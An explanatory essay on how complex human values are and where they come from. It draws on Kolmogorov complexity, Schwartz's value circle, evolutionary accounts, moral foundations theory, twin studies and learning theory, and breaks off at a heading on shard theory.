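# Why human values are complex and how stable they are

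## What it means to call human values complex

Human values are the things people care about and use to guide their choices across many situations, such as health, friendship, fairness and the good opinion of their neighbours. Philosophers, psychologists, anthropologists and economists have all tried to explain where values come from, why people hold so many, and whether they stay the same over a lifetime or a century. Much of this work starts from the observation that human values are complex. But "complex" covers several different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

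A preference is narrower than a value. Someone who picks tea over coffee this morning has a preference, meaning she ranks one option above another. If she picks tea for the sake of her heart, and walks to work and goes to bed early for the same reason, then health is one of her values, and it affects many kinds of decisions. An innate drive is more basic than either. It is a want, or a source of reward, that develops without learning. Babies feel hunger without being taught, but an adult's longing for a particular soup develops over years of eating. The word "value" on its own includes tastes and ambitions as well as moral values. People believe that violating a moral value makes an act wrong or a person blameworthy.

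People also want some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. A commuter's interest in a train ticket is instrumental, because she would lose it if someone offered her a free lift. Her wish to see an old friend is probably intrinsic, since nothing further has to come of the visit. Many wants are both, and we can test whether a want is partly intrinsic by removing the further benefit and seeing if the want remains. A man who took up running for his heart, and who keeps running after his doctor tells him it makes no difference, has come to want running for its own sake.

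### Four claims under one word

Calling human values complex can mean that people have many ends that do not reduce to a single one, or that a full description of those ends would be long. It can also mean that different people want different things, or that pursuing values produces intricate results, such as cities, legal codes and cuisines.

Values can easily be complex in one of these senses without being complex in the others. If everyone in a village shared the same thousand pages of likes and dislikes, their values would take a long time to describe, but nobody would disagree. If people cared only about how sweet their food is, and each preferred a different amount of sweetness, a single number would describe each person's values. A person with exactly two ends, neither of which serves the other, has irreducible values that may still have a short description.

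The usual evidence that people have many ends is a list by the moral philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, the just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. One could try to shorten the list by proposing, for example, that people want freedom only because it makes them happier. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others edited, answers such proposals by looking for a third option that would serve the proposed goal better. A little more freedom may well make someone a little happier, but if happiness were all that mattered, a wire in the brain's pleasure centre would work better, and people could give up their freedom for it. Most people recoil from that, which suggests that they also want freedom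 for its own sake.

The test is good, but it relies on what people say they would refuse, and a committed hedonist can attribute the refusal to habit or a failure of imagination. Arbital concedes that nobody can settle the matter for certain without first determining what makes something valuable.

### How long is the description?

The claim about length is called the complexity-of-value thesis. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* defines it using Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops, counting any input the program reads. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a row of 10,000 ones. A program to print it needs only the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits, and an instruction to print 1 that many times.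 The digits of π look random, but a short program can generate them indefinitely.

To apply the measure to values, someone must first write them down as a string, perhaps as a person's answers to an enormous list of choices. K also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every string. Because of this dependence, Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the value of K for a single object means little on its own. They also prove that no program can compute K in general. Compressing a string shows that K is at most a certain length, but someone may later find a shorter description.

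So nobody has calculated the complexity of human values, and nobody will. The thesis is a conjecture that no short formula captures them. Factual reasoning is different, according to Arbital, because a few principles (prefer simple hypotheses, prefer hypotheses that fit the evidence) go a very long way. The entry comes out of work on artificial intelligence, and it frames the thesis as a claim that a program meant to do right without consulting people any further would have to contain a large amount of data about what is right.

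Part of Arbital's case is a counting argument. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so most strings have no short description. Arbital notes that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The actual fraction is far smaller, below one in 2^79, because ten bytes are eighty bits. This reasoning is sound for strings picked at random, but human values were not picked at random. Natural selection and upbringing both leave patterns, which make values more compressible. The counting argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who offers a one-line theory of value, as Bentham did with pleasure, but it can't show that every such theory fails.

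The thesis is often paired with a stronger claim, the fragility of value, which holds that losing even a small part of the description would ruin the result. LessWrong Wiki compares it to a telephone number: dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone who is 90 per cent like your friend. The stronger claim needs its own defence, because two omissions might take the same number of bits and do very different amounts of harm. Leaving out the need for a conscious being to enjoy things would be a disaster, while leaving out one person's dislike of coriander would give that person a few unpleasant meals.

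### Intricate results from simple aims, and the reverse

Simple values can produce varied behaviour, so the variety of what people do does not show that their values are equally varied. The rules of Go and the aim of winning fit on a card, but the play that follows from them is complex enough to be the subject of many books. Similarly, the desire to survive alone leads people to plough fields, build sea walls and study medicine.

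The computer engineer Wei Dai has warned against inferring values from outcomes or outcomes from values, and was mainly concerned with the second mistake. Dai imagined an alien with every ordinary human value plus an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. While the alien can't fulfil that wish, it lives much as anyone else does. If it gains the means, it makes the universe monotonous, although its values are as complex as before. Dai suggested that people might resemble the alien to some degree, because most human wants are easy to satisfy and perhaps only a few could use the resources of a galaxy. That holds only if the worth of each value is added to the others. If freedom, for example, multiplies the worth of everything else, it continues to matter however large the resources grow.

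### Values and the process that generates them

A person's values are one thing, and the process that produced them is another. Suppose some rule takes in a person's history, accidents included, and gives back that person's values. Then

K(values) ≤ K(generating rule) + K(history) + a constant.

The bound holds because one program that prints the values consists of a fixed instruction to run the rule on the history, followed by the shortest description of the rule and then the shortest description of the history. The shortest program that prints the values cannot be longer than this one. The constant is the length of the instruction.

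The computer also needs a way to find where the rule stops and the history starts. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) uses a plain version of the measure, in which marking that boundary adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the length of one part. In the version that Grünwald and Vitányi adopt, every program carries its own end-mark, so a constant is enough.

The inequality gives only an upper bound. Most of the detail in a person's life leaves no trace in what they want, so the right-hand side may be far larger than the left. The more useful implication is that if a person's values really do take a long description, the length must come from the rule, the history, or both. It is therefore consistent to hold that human nature is simple and human values are complex. Stone Age people had nearly the same genes as people now, and a complete description of those genes would still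 leave out whatever in modern values depends on modern life.

In a toy example, a fair coin decides whether a person likes each of 100 things, such as coriander, brass bands and cold swimming. The rule takes one line, but the result is a string of 100 bits that typically has no description much shorter than itself. Fewer than 2^90 of the 2^100 possible strings have descriptions under 90 bits, so the chance that a given person's tastes need at least 90 bits is more than 99.9 per cent. They never need much more than 100 bits, because a program can list the answers in 100 bits plus a small overhead. Nearly all of the description's length comes from the history of tosses rather than the rule.

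Two people who live by this rule will disagree, on average, about 50 of the 100 items, although their natures are the same. If children instead copy their mother's tastes, the whole family shares one record. Each member's record is as long as before, but they no longer disagree. If the coin is biased and comes up "yes" nine times in ten, as it might where an inborn leaning favours most of the items, the formula that Grünwald and Vitányi give for biased coins yields a typical record of roughly 47 bits.

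Whether the complexity of a record of coin tosses matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a way of splitting a description into a structural part, which holds the regularities, and a random part, which holds the rest. By that standard, the coin-tossed tastes have almost no structure, so one line is enough for a theorist who wants to understand the population, but a cook who wants to please one of its members needs that person's record. Some of the disagreement over whether human values are simple or complex is between people with these two purposes. The toy case has no bearing on whether real tastes owe much to anything like a coin toss, which is a question for experiments.

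### Schwartz's circle of values

Psychologists mostly count kinds of value rather than bits of information. The best-known inventory is in Shalom Schwartz's *Basic Human Values*, which treats values as goals that people find desirable, hold across situations and rank by importance. Norms and attitudes, by contrast, usually concern a particular act or object. Schwartz derives ten basic values from people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive. Conformity, for instance, is on the list because groups break up unless their members restrain impulses that hurt others. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same range of values into nineteen.

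| Basic value | What it aims at | Division in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Undivided |
| Power | Status and control | Dominance; resources; face (on the border with security) |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
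| Conformity | Restraint that avoids harm or offence | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping to custom and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Dependability; caring |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, reflect similar motives and are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides conflict. Someone determined to get a promotion has less time for a friend who needs help, and pursuing novelty undermines old customs. Two axes summarise the circle: self-enhancement versus concern for others, and openness to change versus conservation. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both conflicts.

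The evidence for the pattern is broad. Schwartz reports it in samples from 67 nations, whose members differ a good deal in which values they put first. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed, but no eleventh value emerged from the analyses. The evidence for the nineteen-value version is narrower. It comes from convenience samples totaling 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two-thirds of them university students.

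Dividing human values into ten or nineteen parts doesn't measure how complex they are. Schwartz and colleagues repeat a remark from the original 1992 theory that its way of dividing up the space is "arbitrary", because the motives shade into one another like colours on a colour wheel. A researcher can therefore divide the circle into two, four, ten or nineteen parts without any change in what people want.

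The labels also leave most of the content to the reader. A high score for hedonism shows that pleasure matters to someone, but not whether that person enjoys opera or fried chicken. Recording one answer on a six-point scale for each of the nineteen values takes 19 × log₂ 6, or about 49 bits, roughly half the 100 bits needed for the imaginary person whose 100 likes and dislikes were set by coin toss. The shorter description does not mean that a human being wants less. The 49 bits only pick out one of the possible profiles for a reader who already knows what pleasure, safety and tradition are, and most of the description lies in that knowledge. The statistical maps of the circle are also based on how answers vary together across people, so they would not show anything that everyone wanted equally.

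### Five explanations

*Thou Art Godshatter* asks why brains built by natural selection invented condoms, and the usual answer is that selection gave people many separate wants rather than the single aim of spreading their genes. A simpler account is that people are born with a few drives and develop the rest from them through learning. *Values weren't complex once* attributes the complexity to abundance, arguing that when food and safety are easy to get, basic wants no longer determine what people do, and small, accidental differences in taste matter more. A commenter on that essay suspected that the variety is mostly superficial, and that a simple desire for status motivates people to play both tennis and video games. Societies also teach values, and *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) traces some of the rules of thumb people live by to instinct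 and others to childhood learning and cultural evolution, which also produces the institutions that enforce them.

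## Evolution gave people many separate wants

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations. The copies can pass through a person's own children or through the children of relatives, and biologists call success by either route inclusive fitness. An animal that cared only about inclusive fitness would have no use for sex with contraception, and it would give up sweets as soon as they harmed its chances of having descendants. Hardly anyone is like that. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains how human wants came to differ from the single goal of inclusive fitness.

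### The godshatter argument

One explanation starts from the limits of early brains. An animal that eats fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. No early brain could follow that chain, let alone understand inclusive fitness, but it could repeat whatever felt rewarding. Animals that found sweet food rewarding ate more of it and left more offspring. In the same way, selection attached rewards to building nests, driving off rivals, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex. These all correlated with reproduction in the places where the animals lived, and they came soon enough after an animal's own actions for it to learn how to get them.

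Human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences much later, and they used this ability to get more of what already felt good. They kept wanting the old rewards for their own sake, not as means to a single end. People have since changed their surroundings a great deal, and they still pursue these rewards when doing so no longer helps them reproduce. Yudkowsky's examples include sex with birth control, chocolate and Bach on a CD.

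Yudkowsky argues that an animal could feed itself without a separate want for food. A creature that wanted only descendants would eat without feeling hunger if it knew that starving creatures have none, and it would explore without curiosity if it knew that exploring tends to be useful. Such a creature is possible in principle, but it would need a great deal of biological knowledge, much of which nobody had until the last century. Natural selection might have built that knowledge in, but it works by small changes to what already exists and can't replace a whole system of rewards at once. Yudkowsky compares the result to the human retina, which is backwards in a way no engineer would have designed.

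Contraception is good evidence that people do not aim at reproduction as such, but much weaker evidence about how many things they want by nature. People born with five rewards would invent condoms as readily as people born with five hundred, as long as sex was among them. Yudkowsky's "thousand shards of desire" is a figure of speech. He also leaves room for learning, since in his account genes supply a reward for fatty food and the animal learns which prey tastes best. He counts the love of learning among the inherited rewards, but the argument would work equally well if that love developed from something simpler.

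### From James's instincts to vicarious selectors

William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that humans have more instincts than other animals, and that they look less instinctive only because their instincts so often conflict. His list included fear, curiosity, shyness, acquisitiveness, play and parental love. James also noticed that a creature feels no need to justify its own instincts. People eat because the food tastes good, and he supposed that a broody hen would find it monstrous that anyone could be indifferent to a nest of eggs. The weakness of such lists is that anyone can "explain" a new behaviour by adding an instinct for it.

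A century later, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave a reason to expect many separate mechanisms. The standard for a good meal doesn't help an animal choose a mate, and neither standard helps it spot a cheat. An animal can't replace these standards with one rule, such as "do whatever raises fitness", because it can't observe how its actions affect its fitness. For instance, the harm from mating with a sibling appears in the health of the offspring, too late for the parent to learn from it. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that selection built specialised mechanisms for recurring problems, and that people carry out these adaptations rather than pursue fitness.

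*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) draws on psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a vicarious selector, an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before it can kill the animal. Taste stands in for natural selection when it makes an animal spit out a bitter berry that would have poisoned it. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush altogether. Campbell described these selectors as a nested hierarchy, in which those that evolved later are generally more abstract and work further in advance. Heylighen traces the hierarchy back to the membranes of the first cells, which let food in and kept toxins out.

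Heylighen also claims that the selectors never combine into a single score. Each evaluates one aspect of a situation, and when they conflict, a person has to resolve the conflict through something like an inner discussion. If that is right, people have many ends because evolution never combined the selectors into a common measure. But the claim needs more support than Heylighen gives it. People can choose between a meal and a nap, so the brain must compare them somehow, and that comparison might or might not use a common scale.

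Heylighen is more confident than Yudkowsky that these stand-ins track fitness. A stand-in can fail, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that is poisonous, but selection weeds out animals that make such mistakes systematically, and evolution refines the stand-ins over time. Both writers can be right, because this correction takes many generations. Selection has had a very long time to act on mistakes about poisonous fruit, but only a few generations to act on the effects of reliable contraception.

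Writers who agree that evolution gave people several wants can still disagree about whether there are fewer than ten or hundreds. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into three parts: what people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, it draws on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who sort emotions such as anger, playfulness and attachment into seven brain systems. Sarma and Hay think that much of what people call values came from history rather than directly from those systems.

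### Prepared learning

An inherited want does not have to be complete at birth. In the discussion of his essay *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller relays Tooby and Cosmides's point that genes can leave out any information the surroundings reliably supply. Every child meets objects that fall, so the genes need not specify everything about gravity. Miller compares this to the lungs, which grow properly only in air of the right composition, although nobody would say that they learn their shape from the air.

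In prepared learning, an animal inherits a readiness to learn some associations more easily than others, and experience determines which of them it learns. The psychologists Michael Cook and Susan Mineka tested this with laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. They showed them videotapes of other monkeys reacting with terror, edited so that the terror seemed to be about different objects. The monkeys that watched became afraid of a toy snake or a toy crocodile when the terror was paired with it, but not of flowers or a toy rabbit. In later work, they found that monkeys could learn to use the snake and flower images equally well as signals for food, so the snakes were not simply easier to notice or remember.

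These results suggest that some fears are partly inborn and partly learned. The monkeys were not afraid until they saw another monkey's fear, yet an equally frightened monkey could not teach them to fear a flower. The experiments are also better evidence than a story about the ancestral past, because Cook and Mineka controlled what the animals had seen. But avoiding a predator is a simple want with an obvious benefit, and we would need a further argument to show that people learn to love fairness or freedom in the same way.

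### Moral foundations theory

In 2004, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed that morality builds on several inherited mental mechanisms. Each produces a flash of feeling in response to a certain social pattern, such as a child in pain or a cheat who takes more than a fair share. Culture then shapes how people respond to the feeling and which virtues they build on it. Haidt and Joseph used the idea of prepared learning to explain how an inherited readiness could produce different moralities across cultures.

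Their first list had four items: suffering, reciprocity, hierarchy and purity. They later worked with Jesse Graham and others to split hierarchy into loyalty and authority. This gave the five foundations most studies use, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Haidt then added liberty, partly because economic conservatives complained that the theory misread their idea of fairness, which was that people should get what they have earned. A revised questionnaire published in 2023 measures equality and proportionality separately. Researchers have also proposed honour, ownership, honesty and the avoidance of waste as foundations.

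Haidt and his colleagues acknowledge that the list may change, but it is not clear what would keep an item off it. They ask that a foundation appear in many cultures, provoke an immediate emotional response and feature in people's judgements of one another. They also look for signs of a biological predisposition and a plausible evolutionary advantage. Requiring a plausible advantage rules out very little, because people can invent an evolutionary story for nearly any moral concern, including the dislike of waste. Evidence of a predisposition would be harder to invent, and there is much less of it.

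Other psychologists think the list is too long. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that the supposedly separate foundations all rest on a perception that someone is being harmed, so people who condemn a harmless act of impurity are perceiving a victim. Haidt and Joseph dispute this. Studies in the United States and India also cast doubt on the link between purity and disgust, because violations of the sacred provoked a range of negative feelings, including anger, rather than the specific disgust people feel at rotten meat. When Peter Hatemi and colleagues followed people over time, political ideology predicted which foundations they later endorsed, but the foundations did not predict later ideology. One would expect the reverse if inherited moral feelings came first and politics grew out of them.

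Some parts of morality, such as care for the young and anger at cheats, could still be inherited even if authority and sanctity turn out to be cultural, or if concern about harm underlies several of the foundations.

### Twin studies of values

Twin studies test whether genes affect values. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genetic differences found between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, any extra similarity in values between identical twins should come from their genes.

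The usual model divides the differences between people into a genetic part A, a part C that comes from surroundings the twins share, and a part E that comes from everything else, including errors of measurement. Writing rMZ for the correlation between identical twins and rDZ for the correlation between fraternal twins, the model gives

rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so the heritability A is 2(rMZ − rDZ). If identical twins correlate at 0.45 in how much they value tradition, and fraternal twins at 0.25, the heritability is 2(0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. Shared surroundings account for 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and the remaining 0.55 comes from experiences the twins did not share and from error.

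Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of human values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). In most studies and on most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, and the effect of shared surroundings was generally weaker. That range probably overstates the influence of genes, because a small study can reach statistical significance only when its estimate happens to be large.

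Studies differ on which values are most heritable. *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a study of 695 Australian twins, found a genetic component in all of Schwartz's ten values except achievement, ranging from 10.8 per cent for power to 38 per cent for conformity. But in *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam gave a picture-based survey to 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins and found that self-enhancement, the group that contains power and achievement, was the most heritable, at 47 per cent. Concern for others was 29 per cent heritable and conservation 31 per cent, while openness to change showed no genetic effect.

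Age or culture might explain the conflict, but so might chance. If the Israeli sample divided evenly, it had 87 pairs of each kind. With correlations of 0.45 and 0.25, the formula would give a heritability of 0.40, plus or minus about 0.5. Even with 1,000 pairs of each kind, the margin of error would be about 0.15. Researchers can narrow the margin by leaving shared surroundings out of the model when their effect looks negligible, but the model then attributes any family influence to genes.

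Other study designs support the broad finding. Christian Kandler and colleagues studied 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents (their summary is reproduced in the 2017 blog post *All in the genes dba All in the family*). They found that children resembled their parents in values mainly because of shared genes, and that most of the differences between people came from experiences that family members did not share. Bouchard, Lykken and colleagues found in *The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart* (1990) that identical twins raised apart were about as alike in their social attitudes and leisure interests as those raised together.

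More recent studies extend the finding to particular concerns. *The winding roads to adulthood* (2021) estimated a heritability of 0.53 for young adults' environmental concerns. *People's desire to be in nature and how they experience it* (2022) found that the wish to spend time in nature is also partly heritable. Shared upbringing had little effect on the twins in that study, perhaps because their average age was 60 and their parents' influence had faded.

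*The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) used a score that adds up many genetic variants linked to neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. The score's association with values rose and fell in a wave around Schwartz's circle. This suggests one way genes could affect values without there being a gene for any particular value. Genes affect how anxious a person is, and anxious people may care more about some things than others.

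The size of the genetic effect is much less certain than its existence. In *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev points out that methods based on measured DNA usually give lower heritability figures than twin studies do. For behavioural problems, the DNA figure is 6 per cent and the twin figure is 58 per cent. DNA methods miss some variants, which explains part of such gaps, but the twin formula can also overstate heritability. One reason, which Gusev gives in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, is that twin models count interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability. Suppose a certain temperament makes children devout, but only in religious homes. Identical twins in such a home will both become devout or both not, while fraternal twins will often differ. The formula attributes the whole effect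 to genes, even though it would not occur without the religious home.

### Miller's critique of learning accounts

Miller used findings like these to argue against shard theory, which holds that people learn most of their many wants on top of crude inborn rewards. He argued that if everyone starts with the same few rewards and learns the rest, people's values should differ mainly because their experiences differ, and a shared upbringing should matter a good deal. Twin studies suggest otherwise, even for political and religious values. He added that heritability often rises with age, whereas it should fall as experience accumulates if learning explained the differences. The clearest case is intelligence, where *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (2023) puts heritability at about 40 per cent in childhood and more than 60 per cent in adulthood.

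The replies to Miller start from the definition of heritability, which is the genetic variation in a trait divided by all the variation in that trait, within one population at one time. Genes build human legs, but the number of legs a person has is barely heritable, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions come from accidents. Similarly, if selection had given everyone a want in equal strength, its heritability would be zero. Twin studies measure only how people differ, so they can't be used to count the wants in the godshatter argument.

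High heritability doesn't show that a want is hard-coded. A commenter on Miller's essay asked readers to imagine someone who likes a brand of chocolate, a certain river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things. Each liking obviously doesn't have its own gene. Genes that affect taste contribute to the liking for chocolate. Other genes may affect what kind of scenery the person enjoys, but a first kiss by the river would also make them like it more. If identical twins have similar inborn rewards, they will tend to learn similar likings, and those likings will be heritable even though they were all learned. Researchers studying the desire to be in nature also write that a behaviour can be both learned and heritable.

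This also explains why heritability might rise with age. The same commenter imagined a girl whose inborn rewards incline her towards authoritarian ideas, but whose sheltered childhood keeps her from hearing them. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, comes across the ideas, and finds them appealing. People also choose and shape their own surroundings. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports that measures of "environment" such as parenting and life events are about 25 per cent heritable on average.

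One of shard theory's developers replied that he would guess genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory was about how genes influence values, given how hard it would be for them to specify a concept the brain hasn't learned yet. Miller answered that genes build hands even though nobody can fully describe how. He is right that not knowing the mechanism doesn't rule it out, but heritability still isn't evidence for his account, because we would also expect it if people learned their values and were born with differences in what they find rewarding.

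Miller's evidence counts against the ideas that everyone starts with identical rewards and that parents are the main reason people raised in one society differ in their values. It does not show that upbringing in the wider sense is unimportant. In a twin study, shared surroundings are those that make twins in one home more alike than children from different homes. The twins in a study usually all grow up in the same country and decade, so anything their society teaches every child does not add to the differences among them, and the formula cannot detect it.

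## A few innate drives grow into many learned wants

People can learn values that are also heritable, so twin studies cannot show how many wants people are born with. According to one old view, newborns want little more than food, warmth and relief from pain, and experience builds later wants from these, such as the wish for money or a clear conscience.

### Money and virtue

The English clergyman John Gay (not the playwright) proposed this view in 1731 as an argument against an inborn moral sense. He thought people first approve of virtue because they see that it brings happiness, then forget the reason but go on approving. In the same way, misers first want money for what it can buy and later want it for itself. The physician David Hartley credited Gay with the idea and built a theory of psychology on it in *Observations on Man* (1749). Hartley listed seven classes of pleasure and pain,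 starting with bodily sensation. He argued that the other six, including ambition, sympathy and the moral sense, grow from sensation through association.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill used the idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to defend the ethical theory that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He acknowledged that some people want virtue for itself, but argued that virtue starts as a means to happiness and can become part of it. He noted that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but people who associate it with the things it buys can come to want it intensely for its own sake.

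G. E. Moore attacked this answer in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire. Moore found a "naked and glaring contradiction" between that argument and the admission that some people desire money for itself. Calling money a part of happiness doesn't help if happiness means pleasure and the absence of pain, because money is neither. The objection damages Mill's ethics but not his psychological claim that people can come to desire money for itself. That claim goes further on Moore's reading, because the miser has acquired an end that is no longer pleasure.

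### Secondary drives and functional autonomy

In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists tried to turn association into a theory they could test on animals. Clark Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943) started from primary drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, and proposed that an animal repeats whatever reduces a drive. A sight or sound that regularly comes just before the relief becomes somewhat rewarding in itself, and one that regularly comes with pain can arouse a secondary drive, fear. Neal Miller demonstrated this with rats that had received shocks in a white compartment. When he put them back without any shocks and closed the door, many learned to turn a wheel that opened it. When he disconnected the wheel, they learned to press a bar to escape instead.

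In 1936, John Wolfe reported that he had taught chimpanzees to use poker chips somewhat like money, by putting them into a vending machine that gave them grapes. The chimpanzees then worked a weighted lever for chips nearly as readily as for grapes. They learned to prefer blue chips, which bought two grapes, to white chips, which bought one, and to brass chips, which bought nothing. When some chips bought food and others bought water, hungry animals mostly chose the food chips and thirsty animals the water chips.

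How much Wolfe's chimpanzees wanted a chip depended on what it would buy and whether they needed it, as we would expect if they wanted chips as a means to something else. The experiment shows that an arbitrary object can motivate hard work, but it doesn't show the next step in Mill's account, where people come to want money for its own sake.

Gordon Allport proposed in 1937 that adult motives often become functionally autonomous, meaning that they continue after the original reason for them has gone. One of his examples was a former sailor who may have first gone to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, but he longs for the sea as strongly as ever. Allport also described craftsmen who feel compelled to do careful work even when careless work would pay better. He thought that tracing such motives back to hunger or fear revealed their history but very little about the adult.

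Most people can think of an example from their own lives, but examples can't show that a motive has lost all outside support. The banker, for instance, may miss the company of other sailors or the respect he had on board. The term "functional autonomy" also names the change without explaining it. Learning theorists' account of how value moves from one thing to another helps show why the change is puzzling.

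### How a cue acquires value

Suppose a bell rings before a hungry animal gets food. Let V be the value the animal has come to attach to the bell, r the reward that follows it, and α the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. A simple rule for what the animal learns on each trial is

V ← V + α(r − V).

The term in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better the outcome was than the animal expected after hearing the bell. If V starts at 0, food counts as r = 1 and α = 0.5, the first pairing raises V to 0.5. The next error is only 0.5, so V rises by half of that, to 0.75. The third pairing raises it to 0.875. As V approaches 1, the food surprises the animal less, so the animal learns less from each pairing.

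When the food stops, r becomes 0, so the rule reduces to V ← 0.5V. The value halves each time the bell rings, from 0.875 to about 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11. After ten bells without food, it is below 0.001.

Value can also pass from one cue to another. If a light comes on before the bell, the bell's value can replace r, and a single pairing raises the light's value from 0 to 0.5 × 0.875, or about 0.44. Value can move back from grapes to chips in the same way, and from chips to the lever that earns them. There is good evidence that the brain does something similar. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. Early in training, the neurons fired when the juice arrived, and later they fired at the signal. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped when the juice was due, which is what a negative prediction error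 would look like.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses this distinction between reward and value to define human values. In learning theory, a situation has high value if one can reliably get from it to a reward. An animal therefore benefits from treating situations that are each one step away from the same reward as the same kind of thing. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. The person comes to value both the concept and the situations that fall under it for their own sake.

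The same mechanism would make feelings spread. In Sotala's example, people who are afraid of snakes turn down a trip to the zoo. They may become anxious about any situation where someone might invite them to a zoo, and then about anything that might lead to such a situation.

The simple rule cannot be the whole mechanism, however. Sotala describes rats that dislike intensely salty tastes but start to want salt when their bodies run short of it, even before they have tasted it in that state. The rule changes V only after a new outcome, and these rats had not had one. Their brains must have recalculated the value of salt from the condition of their bodies, and Wolfe's thirsty chimpanzees may have chosen the right chips in the same way.

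### Why some wants outlast their source

According to the rule, the banker's longing for the sea should have faded long ago, because each year ashore in which sailing earned him nothing should have lowered its value. Similarly, a miser should lose interest in coins he never spends. Psychologists have offered several reasons why such wants may persist.

An animal can stop responding to a cue without forgetting what it learned. Ivan Pavlov found that dogs that had stopped salivating to a signal often began again after a rest. Mark Bouton later showed that animals that learn in one place that a signal no longer matters may still respond to it in another. The animals seem to keep the old lesson and add a new one about when it fails, and a single number V cannot represent both.

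Irregular rewards also make a habit last longer. An animal that got food after every bell soon notices when the food stops, but one that got it after only one bell in five has no reason to be surprised by a few bells without food. The rule wrongly predicts that the second animal will give up sooner, because it gives that animal a lower V. In ordinary life, the rewards of money and virtue are irregular and rarely stop altogether, so wants based on them should fade slowly.

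Avoidance also keeps fears from fading. People who stay away from the zoo because they fear snakes never have the safe encounters that would reduce their fear. Avoidance explains lasting fears better than lasting pleasures, since people who love something usually keep going back to it.

New rewards can also come to sustain a want. A craftsman who once worked carefully to keep his job may now do so because he enjoys his own skill and the admiration of other craftsmen. His motive is then independent of its first source but still depends on some reward. This makes Allport's theory hard to test. An experimenter would have to remove every reward that might sustain the motive, including the person's own satisfaction, and it would then be unclear whether what remained was a motive.

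In animal experiments, the closest thing to a means becoming an end is a habit. In 1982, C. D. Adams published studies of rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. He made the pellets repulsive by pairing them with an injection that caused illness. Rats with a little training then pressed less, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. Their behaviour no longer depended on its original purpose, but they don't seem to have acquired a new end, since they no longer wanted the pellets and showed no sign of caring about pressing levers. Some apparent functional autonomy in people, such as checking a phone that never has good news on it, may be the same kind of habit.

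Learned likings may last longer than learned expectations, but they do fade. In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something because it appears together with something they already like or dislike, as when an unfamiliar face appears beside a pleasant picture. In a 2010 review of 214 studies, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues tested some researchers' view that these likings survive when the pairings stop. Pairing had a moderate effect, shifting liking by about half a standard deviation on average (d = 0.52), but the effect was smaller when researchers measured it after showing the item alone several times. It was also stronger in people who had noticed the pairings. Laboratory sessions are typically short, though, and may be a poor guide to a liking built up over 30 years.

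### Shard theory

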